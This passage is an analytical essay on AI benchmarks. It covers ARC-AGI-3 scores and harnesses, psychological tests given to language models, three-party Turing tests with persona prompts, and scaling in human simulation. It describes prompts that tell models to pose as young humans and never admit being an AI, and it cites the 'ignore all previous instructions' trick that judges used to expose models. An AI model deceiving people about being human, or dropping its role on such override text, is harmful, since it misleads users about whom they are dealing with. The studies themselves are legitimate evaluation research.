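ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The score compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level of every game in no more actions than this human baseline.

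This measure is close to Chollet's idea because each action is a piece of experience, but it does not count computation. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, so it can use more compute to take fewer actions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, therefore also plots scores against cost, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* treats efficiency as part of intelligence.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best commercial model scored 0.51 per cent. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize keeps back for testing, and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. The low scores were partly due to the harness, the software that shows a model the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed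 175,000 characters, so the model used most of its compute working out the same game again and again. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead. With that version, Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3 per cent with a sixth as many output tokens, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026).

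In September, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, took the test with two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves its reasoning and summarises long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
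|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning effort raised the score by 24 points and nearly halved the cost. Astra needed fewer actions when it reasoned harder about each one, so it made fewer model calls. Compute per move rose while total compute fell, so a chart of score against total cost would wrongly suggest that more compute lowers the score. With the adapter, extra effort made almost no difference because there was little room to improve.

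By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent with the standard harness. Faisal reports a larger gap for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 97.5 and 49.8 per cent respectively. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 per cent, so the choice of harness can determine which company appears to lead. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, notes that different harnesses can change one model's reported score several-fold, and argues that every result should come with a record of the harness used.

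The figures don't fully support the conclusion Constantin (2026) draws in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With similar settings, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, and that was on the public games, which seem to be easier. With ARC Prize's own harness, the best semi-private score rose by about 55 points from Sol to Astra, and the adapter added another 36 at maximum effort. The rise from 8 per cent to nearly 100 within two months required both the new model and the new setup.

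A more elaborate harness can make up for much of the difference between the models. Zeng's team built one that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, and no change to the model's parameters, Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games. Some of that came from using more compute, since when a game scored below 80, the system replayed it at a higher effort and kept the better result. The team could also study the public games while designing the harness. Still, Sol seems to have mainly lacked a method for using the compute. Astra arrived at a similar method largely by itself. ARC Prize found that it wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan.

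How Astra acquired that habit is much less clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, a description too general to separate the effect of a larger training run from that of better methods. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, complained about this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, and expected more trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, where answers are hard to check. Inference compute is probably not the main cause of the later gains, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

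### Tests made for people

Psychologists have long used puzzles that require little knowledge. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common part of intelligence testing, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of patterns and has to work out the missing one. In March 2026, researchers at KAIST in South Korea adapted these matrices and two other tests into a battery called NeuroCognition, which they describe in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They gave it to ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and to small groups of people.

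People averaged 81 per cent correct on matrices shown as pictures, while nine volunteers averaged 43 per cent on matrices written as strings of symbols. Models did better with the symbols, and the best of them beat the volunteers. Turning off step-by-step reasoning improved scores on the multiple-choice version in the four models that allowed it. The KAIST team suspects that long reasoning made the models more likely to be misled by the wrong options. The effect was mixed when models had to write the answer themselves or read pictures.

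In the second test, the player searches for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid reopening boxes that cannot contain one. It normally tests memory, since people mostly struggle to remember where they have looked. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the team gave each model the full history of its moves. Several models struggled to use this record and scored close to zero on the harder picture version, while people with the same history scored 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 on one version when the picture came with a text description that added no new information.

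Models did best on the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. The player has to discover whether to match cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule then changes without warning. Several models reached the human range. The weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule, when they stopped following it or went back to one that earlier feedback had shown to be wrong.

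The evidence on whether such scores rise with a model's scale is only indirect. Most of the ten models are commercial, with undisclosed sizes, so nobody can plot their results against parameters or training compute. The team cites CogBench, a study of 40 models on seven psychological experiments, which found that size and training on human ratings were the main influences on how closely models behaved like people. NeuroCognition's overall score also correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. That average is a good stand-in for general ability, since ten of those benchmarks each correlated above 0.76 with the general factor in the team's analysis of 156 models. If compute raises that factor, it should usually raise the overall NeuroCognition score too.

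The picture matrices are an exception. Their scores had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09) but a strong correlation with ARC-AGI-2 scores (0.87). The second comparison included only six models, so this is weak evidence that visual puzzles require something that ordinary benchmarks miss and general scaling might not provide.

Turning a model's matrix score into an IQ is even more misleading. An IQ compares a person with other people, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 56 per cent of the symbolic matrices correctly when it chose from eight options, and 38.5 per cent when it had to write the answer. Measured against the nine volunteers, it would have an IQ of about 112 in the first format and 95 in the second, although the volunteers' average score hardly changed. Nine people are far too few to set a real IQ scale,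 but a larger sample would not remove the model's sensitivity to the format.

A person's matrix score is informative because it predicts how they will do on many other tasks, which relies on people having broadly similar strengths and weaknesses. Roughly the same versions of the tests were difficult for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as for people, and their results matched people's about as consistently as one person's match another's. The other eight models either showed no such agreement or showed the reverse pattern, doing relatively well on versions that people found hard and badly on those that people found easy.

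## What decides the outcome of an imitation test

Written instructions can decide whether a trained model loses to people or beats them in an imitation test. Jones and Bergen (2026) found in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that telling GPT-4.5 what sort of person to play raised the share of games in which judges took it for the human from 36 to 73 per cent. The model and the compute used to train it were the same in both cases.

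### The persona experiment

In a study first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen used the three-party form of the test. Each judge had a split screen and exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which was the person and why. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the hidden person. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

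All the language models received a basic prompt with instructions to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. It also included the rules, some recent news, and things the human players would know, such as the pay or the current list of courses. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B also received a persona prompt, with instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They also included ELIZA, a keyword program from the 1960s, in the test to check that the judges could recognise a weak machine.

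The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human:

| Machine | Persona prompt | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
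| GPT-5 | Yes | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |

The persona prompt added 37 points for GPT-4.5 and 18 for Llama, and the gains were fairly similar in the two groups. Differences between judges cannot explain the gains, because each judge was due to meet machines with and without the persona. Extra computation cannot explain them either. Even if the persona instructions were a thousand tokens long, Llama would need only about 8 × 10^14 FLOP to process them once, roughly one fifty-billionth of its training compute.

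Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, which used no training compute. This is strong evidence that training compute alone is not enough to pass. It is much weaker evidence about whether compute is necessary, because Jones and Bergen did not give the persona prompt to any small model. They didn't give it to GPT-4o either, so that model's 21 per cent doesn't show how well it could do with a persona.

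GPT-4.5 and Llama, the two models tested with the persona prompt, were almost level without it, but GPT-4.5 was 17 points ahead with it. A more capable model may be better at acting on such instructions. However, the two models also differ in their data and post-training, so the gap can't be attributed to compute.

### What counts as passing

A machine that nobody can tell from a person should win about half its games. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50 per cent. A simple version of the calculation is:

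z = (win rate − 0.5) ÷ √(0.25 ÷ number of games)

If judges were guessing, z would fall below about −1.64 less than 5 per cent of the time. Among the students, Llama with the persona won 49 of 108 games, which gives a z of −0.96, so it passed. ELIZA won 11 of 60, which gives a z of −4.9, so it failed. ELIZA's failure suggests that the judges were paying attention, since a machine could also win half its games against inattentive judges.

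This criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 32 of its 76 games on Prolific, giving a z of −1.38, which technically counts as a pass. With the same win rate over four times as many games, z would be −2.75 and it would fail. GPT-4.5's result with the persona does not have this problem, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups.

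GPT-4.5 had a win rate of 73 per cent, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. In a sense, the judges could tell GPT-4.5 from a person but were wrong about which was which. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* that a machine should never outperform people in this test, and that such a result means the experiment was flawed.

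Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each player with their own idea of how people and machines behave. Some people fit that idea better than others, and a machine can fit it better than most people do. This seems right to me as an account of the judges, but it changes the meaning of a win rate above 50 per cent, which then measures how well a machine matches people's expectations of a human.

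### Comparing one model with another

Jones and Bergen ran a third study to test whether longer games would make the machines easier to identify. Nobody could stop before 15 minutes. The study had 205 players from Prolific and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games and Llama won 56 per cent, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17 per cent.

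GPT-5's score of 59 per cent, against GPT-4.5's 76 per cent on Prolific, does not show that the newer model is worse at passing, because the length of the game changed along with the model. Llama and ELIZA also did worse in the longer games. Llama's fall from 65 to 56 per cent is the best available estimate of how the extra ten minutes affected a language model, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in nine.

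There is also no sign that GPT-5's greater general ability helped it. It scored well above GPT-4.5 on the benchmark scale built by Ho's team, but that score came from a setting in which it reasons at length, and Jones and Bergen used the chat version. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 and Llama had the same kind of prompt and judges, and the gap of under four points between them could easily be due to chance.

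Earlier experiments partly support the idea that newer models do better. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, first released in 2024, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) had each judge talk for five minutes to one partner, a person or a machine. Judges took GPT-4 for a person 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people 67 per cent. GPT-3.5 also took part, but Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) note in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that GPT-4 was the only machine to fool judges more than half the time. When Jones's team later gave GPT-4's prompt to GPT-4o, students took it for a person 77 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for real people.

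GPT-4 and GPT-4o had the same prompt but different judges, so even this is not a clean comparison of models. In the three-party games, GPT-4o's score fell by 56 points to 21 per cent, for at least two reasons. It no longer had a persona, and the judges could now compare it directly with a person.

Rahimov's team came closest to testing a small model with a persona. They used a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters, and some prompts told it to be sarcastic, make typing errors, hesitate and never admit to being an AI. In five-minute games with two chats side by side, judges picked the machine as the human in 2 of 29 games without these instructions and 9 of 31 with them. The small model also gained from the prompt, but its win rate of 29 per cent was still only about half that of the Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

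That is what one would expect if a persona works better with a more capable model. But Rahimov's team also made the test harder. They paid a bonus to both the judge and the hidden person when the judge was right, gave each player only one role, and used a quiz to screen out people who had not read the instructions. They also used a different prompt. Model size could account for all or only some of the gap.

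The same small model did far better in an easier test. When judges had two minutes with a single partner, they took the prompted version for a person 56 per cent of the time. Every partner in those chats was a machine, so there is no human rate to compare this with. But a model small enough to run on a phone can apparently pass for a person about half the time when judges have little time and no second partner to compare it with.

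### What judges look for

Turing imagined judges asking about sonnets, chess and arithmetic. In Jones and Bergen's games, judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of conversations. Small talk about the players' day or job came up in 61 per cent, and questions about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent. In 19 per cent, the judge asked whether the player was human.

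Judges' reasons were also mostly about manner. They most often mentioned writing style (27 per cent), such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation (23 per cent). Some said they could "just tell". A more capable model gives better answers to hard questions, but few judges asked any.

Ignorance was a good sign of a person. Verdicts that relied on a player's lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. The value of any such cue depends on a ratio:

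odds that the player is human = chance that a person shows the cue ÷ chance that a machine shows it

Suppose a player is equally likely to be a person or a machine, and the judge asks an obscure question that 80 per cent of people cannot answer but an ordinary chat assistant fails to answer only 5 per cent of the time. A player who doesn't know the answer is then 16 times as likely to be a person as a machine. If a persona prompt makes the machine claim ignorance 80 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1, and a claim of ignorance no longer helps the judge tell them apart. A judge who still expects machines to know everything will take it as evidence of a person anyway.

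Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish, which differs a good deal between formal writing and everyday speech. Judges explicitly relied on colloquial Finnish in 23 of their assessments, always taking it as a sign of a person. Because the colloquial answer had usually come from the machine, they were wrong 15 times and right only twice. They were undecided the other 6 times.

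ELIZA benefited by accident from judges' expectations of AI. Several judges decided it was human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they thought an AI would not be. This helps to explain how a program with almost no ability could match GPT-4o when GPT-4o had no persona and presumably sounded like the helpful assistant its developers had trained it to be.

The judges who did best said something strange, such as typing nonsense, or told the player to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a language model drop its role. Few judges used these tactics, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Asking about the weather or human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about falling in love and the feel of the wind, so they can easily describe them.

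Students were harder to fool than people on Prolific. They asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they were more accurate with nearly every kind of question, so their choice of questions wasn't the main reason. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on shared knowledge, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. The persona may also have stood out less among students, because the real people they compared it with were mostly young too.

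Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the issue is no longer "raw brainpower" and that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. The result therefore depends on what judges currently believe about machines, and it could change as judges learn, even if the machines stay the same.

### How reply delays hide the hardware

Jones and Bergen's software held back each of the machine's replies in proportion to its length and that of the message before it, which amounts to:

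delay = a × characters in the reply + b × characters in the previous message

Here *a* is the time a person needs to type a character and *b* is the time they need to read one, and neither depends on the computer.

Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, used a typing speed of 40 words a minute for a similar purpose. At that speed, a twenty-word reply takes 30 seconds. Llama-3.1-405B would generate it in about 3 seconds at 10 tokens a second, or about 0.03 seconds at the 969 tokens a second that Cerebras reported. Both are well under 30 seconds, so the judge would see the reply at the same moment.

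The judge therefore cannot notice any speed beyond a human typist's, though a developer could use the spare time for private reasoning. At 969 tokens a second, a model could generate about 29,000 tokens in 30 seconds, which might help with a hard question but less obviously with small talk.

Other experimenters hid the machine's speed in different ways. Segersven and Henttonen's software showed the judge both answers at once. The system built by Wellyanto's team waited at least ten seconds before it began to type and took about 25 seconds in all, compared with a median of 26 seconds for people. People's delays varied much more than the machine's, but none of the players who suspected an AI mentioned its timing.

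Temtsin's team, by contrast, used the prompt to tell GPT-4-Turbo to wait before answering, to simulate thinking and typing. A language model only produces text, so it cannot wait on request. Unless the software added its own delay, fast replies may have helped the judges identify the machine.

### Games without a time limit

Temtsin's team think that machines have passed imitation tests because the time limits were short. They ran 37 games with no time limit at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and 36 of the judges correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. They also ran 37 games of Turing's original version, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The judges were right in only 16 of those games, so the men fooled them far more often than the machine did.

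Game length is probably not the main reason for this result. The games with the machine lasted 14 minutes on average, about as long as Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games, in which judges did not reliably identify GPT-5 or Llama. In the New Zealand experiment, game length did not predict whether the judge was right.

The machine and its instructions differed more. The team chose GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, partly because it was cheap. Its prompt told it to write formally, in at most two sentences, with frequent grammatical mistakes, whereas Jones and Bergen's persona used slang. People expect a chat assistant to write formally, so the prompt may have lowered the model's performance as much as its age did. The team say their result may generalise to other language models, but the later results for GPT-5 are evidence against this.

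Segersven and Henttonen also set no time limit. They expected their machine to fail because Finnish is scarce in training data and earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns. In May 2026, 36 people completed games against OpenAI's GPT-5.2, each acting as judge in one conversation and as the hidden person in another. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided.

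The judges' verdicts look like guessing, but with 33 decided verdicts, their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 34 to 69 per cent. The software also gave the model the length of the person's answer so that the model could match it. The games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions, so removing the limit does not by itself ensure thorough questioning.

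### Speech and imitation of a particular person

Machines do much worse when people can hear them. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded short spoken conversations between volunteers and nine speech systems, including GPT-4o. They asked 397 people to listen and say whether the second speaker was human. Listeners judged the systems to be human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for those speaking Chinese.

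The systems failed even though several features of the test favoured them. Listeners could not ask questions, and Li's team evened out the pauses and removed recordings in which a system revealed what it was. The systems scored close to people on logic and on remembering the conversation. They were weaker in rhythm, emotion and character, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath. More skill with language would not obviously fix any of these weaknesses.

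Listeners who knew AI well were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who knew it least. But Jones and Bergen found that in typed conversation, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably improved a judge's accuracy. Experience may help people recognise synthetic voices more than synthetic writing.

Imitating one particular person requires information that no general model has. Wellyanto's team built a system to impersonate their lead author to his friends. The system used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, without further training. For each reply, it gave the model about 31,000 tokens, including an autobiography, the results of a personality test, and relevant extracts from an archive of 434,085 messages covering ten years.

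The machine imitated a man, and the judges were friends of his who did not know that a machine was playing. They picked it over another friend pretending to be him in 7 of 10 games, and over the man himself in 7 of 20. With so few games, either result could be due to chance, so the experiment shows little more than that such a system can sometimes fool close friends.

The model had picked up the habits of the man it was imitating but overdid them, using too many emojis and the same greeting three times. It did not push back when a friend called him incompetent, and it ignored a reference to a bachelor party they had both attended. The prompt, which told the model to stay on topic, may have caused some of these mistakes.

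Results are also mixed in group conversations. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in mixed groups and judged one another, and some of the models still passed for human.

### Whether the prompt is the experimenter's work

If a model passes only after researchers tell it how to behave, the researchers seem to deserve part of the credit. Temtsin's team compare the personas in such experiments to Eugene Goostman, a chatbot whose developers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. Some judges in a 2014 contest may have excused its poor answers because of that persona. Segersven and Henttonen argue more generally that a prompt contains its author's knowledge of people, so it is hard to tell how much of the performance comes from the model.

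Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind, and that people wrote all of ELIZA's. A language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a persona prompt, and that nobody would draw a different conclusion from its success.

This is a good answer to whether a machine passed, if the machine includes its prompt. Turing expected programmers to supply tricks such as deliberate arithmetic mistakes. The answer is weaker as an explanation of why the machine succeeded, because the persona prompt supplied knowledge of what judges look for. With the basic prompt, which told them to seem human, the models either lacked that knowledge or failed to use it.

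Jones and Bergen also deny that the persona is just a trick, because the machine has to seem more human than the real person beside it. But if judges mostly go by style, a trick of style may beat a person who writes plainly. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the human players were not told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang, and that they might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been.

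Segersven and Henttonen tried to remove the researcher's contribution by asking the model to write its own role prompt. The model's prompt described an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who does not try to seem intelligent or helpful, leaves some sentences unfinished, forgets details, and avoids lists and balanced arguments. The researchers added only an instruction about length.

So at least one recent model can work out much of what it takes to seem human when asked directly. Bergen had doubted that models were good at this. GPT-5.2 may have learned some of it from published accounts of earlier Turing tests, and since every game used the prompt, nobody knows how the model would have done without the prompt.

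A prompt also only helps a model that can follow it. ELIZA could not use a description of an introverted student, and the small Llama model did better with instructions but still lost most of its side-by-side games. Training the persona into a model would make the prompt unnecessary, but a person or another model would still have to choose the examples of how people talk.

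## Whether larger models imitate people better

Larger models are better at predicting which answer or option people will choose, but beyond a certain size they get worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. They also don't reliably write more like people unless developers have trained them on human writing for that purpose.

### Predicting what people choose

The best-controlled experiment is in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* by Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026). They tested 85 base models that had the same design and were trained on text from the same collection. The models had 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters and used 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP in training. Every question was multiple choice, so the team could compare the probability a model gave each option with people's choices.

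One task used the World Values Survey, an international opinion poll. The model had to predict how answers were distributed within a group defined by country, sex, age, education and other traits. Another task used Psych-101, a large collection of psychological experiments. The model was given a participant's earlier choices and rewards and had to predict the next choice. The last task used a study that has followed a sample of Americans since 1986. The model had to use each person's earlier answers to predict what they said about their life in 2019.

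The error in predicting people's answers, called the loss, fell steadily as training compute grew. A straight-line trend explained 97 per cent of the variation in loss for the psychological experiments, 88 per cent for the life outcomes and 85 per cent for the opinions. Each line was fitted only to the best model at each compute budget, so these figures are based on far fewer than 85 data points. Nobody had trained the models for these tasks, so they must have learned the skill from web pages.

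To estimate what a lower loss is worth, Ziems and colleagues measured both loss and accuracy in 35 other base models with up to 70 billion parameters. If loss falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, then:

extra compute needed = 10^(required fall in loss ÷ fall per tenfold increase)

Their estimates for two tasks differ greatly:

| | A choice experiment by Gershman | Life outcomes in 2019 |
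|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy so far | 72% | 65% |
| Target accuracy | 90% | 70% |
| Required fall in loss | 0.7 to 0.2 | 0.9 to 0.54 |
| Extra compute needed | about 40 times | over 1,000 times |
| Implied fall in loss per tenfold increase | 0.31 | less than 0.12 |

In Gershman's experiment, people chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Loss falls faster with compute there than for the life outcomes. A 0.1 fall in loss also adds 3.6 percentage points of accuracy in Gershman's experiment, but only 1.4 for the life outcomes. According to the team's fitted line, accuracy on the life outcomes would reach only about 77 per cent even if loss fell to zero.

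The best model on the life outcomes was Yi 1.5, which has 34 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, using about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. A gain of five points would take a thousand times as much compute, 7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than xAI used for Grok 4. But the rate of improvement comes from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, so the estimate extends the trend about seven-millionfold. Ziems and colleagues say that such figures indicate only rough magnitudes. The 40-fold estimate may also be too optimistic, because people's choices are partly random. If they are random enough, no model can reach a loss of 0.2.

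### Where more compute did not help

Ziems and colleagues do not expect scale alone to improve predictions in at least a third of the psychological experiments. In one experiment, participants chose between options with related payoffs, so learning about one option helped them judge others. Loss there did not fall at all with scale. The models predicted people well when the payoffs were independent and stable, but people seem to use different shortcuts from the models when generalising. Scale also did little to improve predictions of choices between risky gambles. People's aversion to risk can change between sessions, which makes those choices hard for any model to predict.

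The team tested whether the models had simply lacked examples of the experiments by training seven models with between 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters on 16 million tokens from Psych-101. On four of the five experiments where size had helped least, the largest models still did not do significantly better than the smallest. Size did help on the fifth, which concerned differences in people's patience, so the models had probably just seen too few examples of those differences. It also helped on two experiments included for comparison, so the extra training had worked.

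Populations that appear rarely in English web text are a different kind of exception. Among the 35 larger models, general ability explained 60 per cent of the variation in how well they predicted Canadians' opinions, but only 8 per cent for people in Myanmar and 6 per cent for those in Pakistan. The link between ability and accuracy was stronger for regions whose big cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text.

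In the controlled models, though, more compute steadily reduced the loss for Myanmar, by about 0.25 for each tenfold increase. The best of the larger models had a loss of 0.48 there, and Ziems and colleagues calculate that 83 times as much compute could bring it close to zero. That assumes the loss keeps falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase. If 0.25 is instead the exponent of a power law, as in the team's own equation, 83 times the compute would only reduce the loss to about 0.16.

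### Larger models and longer reasoning

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested 45 models, including commercial chat assistants, on 20 sets of questions about opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality. People from more than 130 countries had already answered the questions. The score, in simplified form, is:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from people ÷ random guess's distance from people)

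The distance between two sets of answers is the share of answers that would have to change for the sets to match. Suppose 80 per cent of people say yes to a question. An even split is 30 points away. A model that predicts 70 per cent is 10 points away, which is two-thirds closer, so it scores 67.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split. Scores generally rose with the logarithm of model size. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion-parameter model scored −12.0, the 32-billion one 23.8 and the 72-billion one 27.6. The roughly tenfold increase from 3 to 32 billion parameters added 36 points, while the increase from 32 to 72 billion added less than 4, equivalent to about 11 points per tenfold increase. In this family, at least, the gains seem to shrink even on a logarithmic scale.

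Extra inference compute made almost no difference. Claude's score fell by 1.3 points when it could reason for up to 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1's fell by 1.4 when it was prompted to think step by step. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 1.2 points from higher reasoning effort, and DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.3 from step-by-step thinking. Hu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning makes a model's predictions too rational, because people often answer such questions quickly and by rough rules. They tested only four models, but the same kind of reasoning helps much more in mathematics.

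### Writing replies that pass for human

Size helped much less when models had to write. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models to reply to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a program, called a classifier, to tell these replies from replies written by people. A classifier that cannot tell them apart is right 50 per cent of the time.

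When the models were given only a description of the user, a classifier detected every model's replies with at least 85 per cent accuracy. Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than some models with 7 billion or 8 billion.

Describing the user's personality barely helped the model imitate them, although a persona prompt had made a large difference in Jones and Bergen's games. The judges in those games were people with a few minutes to decide, while the classifier was trained on a large set of labelled replies. Showing the model ten of the user's posts reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and adding relevant earlier posts reduced it by another 2 to 10.

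Pagan and colleagues also had each model write 20 replies to every post and kept the one that a second program rated most human-like. This usually reduced the classifier's accuracy by a further 5 to 10 points. Extra inference compute can therefore make text more human-like if it is used to generate several replies and select the most human-like one, although longer reasoning did not help in Hu's tests.

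The replies that looked most human were rarely the closest in meaning to what the real user had written. When the team selected one reply for looking human and one for matching the user's meaning, both methods picked the same reply only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance.

### Why the results differ

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model only has to estimate the probability of a few options. A written reply involves dozens of choices about words, punctuation and tone, and slight biases in those choices can add up. Suppose a machine is on average 5 per cent more likely than a person to write each word of a 40-word reply. It is then 1.05^40, or about seven, times as likely to write the whole reply. A model can therefore predict opinions well and still be easy to detect from its writing.

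The conclusion that size does not help with writing also rests on one large model. The closest comparison in Pagan's study is between the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One pair can show that a larger model isn't always harder to detect, but not establish a trend. Ziems and colleagues, by contrast, had 85 models that differed only in size and training length.

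How a model was trained probably matters most. Ziems and colleagues used only base models. Most attempts to simulate people instead start with a chat assistant and tell it to play a person, which works against its training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with training base models on messages that real people had sent to ChatGPT.

Larger assistants were not consistently better at acting as users when prompted to do so. GPT-4o-mini stayed in the role of a user in 80 per cent of test conversations, but the larger GPT-4o did so in only 39 per cent and slipped back into answering questions in the rest. Among models trained on real messages, the one with 8 billion parameters beat the one with 1 billion on all six measures of user behaviour. The larger model was also less uncertain when predicting what users would write in a separate set of conversations.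 Its uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens, compared with 10.3 for the smaller model.

The starting model also mattered. When Naous and colleagues gave the same training to instruction-tuned models, the larger one ended up worse than the smaller, at 27.3 tokens against 18.5. The two models came from different releases, so size was not the only difference, but the result fits the idea that an assistant's habits are hard to train away.

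Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found the same pattern with an indirect measure. They used simulated users to train a small assistant, then compared it with the original on requests from real people. If the simulated users behave realistically, the training should help.

| Simulated user | Parameters | Trained assistant beats the original |
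|---|---|---|
| Trained on human messages | 7 billion | 67.9% |
| Trained on human messages | 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Trained on human messages | 32 billion | 75.0% |
| Assistant playing a role | 14 billion | 60.0% |
| Assistant playing a role | 32 billion | 63.3% |

The rise to 75 per cent was statistically significant, but the difference between the two role-playing models was not. Suh and colleagues think that a stronger assistant writes more fluently when it plays a user, but that this fluency does not make it more typical of real users.

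### The conflict between being right and being human-like

A good imitator has to reproduce people's mistakes. Suppose 60 per cent of people solve a puzzle and the other 40 per cent all give the same wrong answer. One model gives the two answers probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, while another is 99 per cent sure of the right answer. Their losses in predicting a randomly chosen person are:

human-like model: −0.6 × ln(0.60) − 0.4 × ln(0.40) = 0.67

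accurate model: −0.6 × ln(0.99) − 0.4 × ln(0.01) = 1.85

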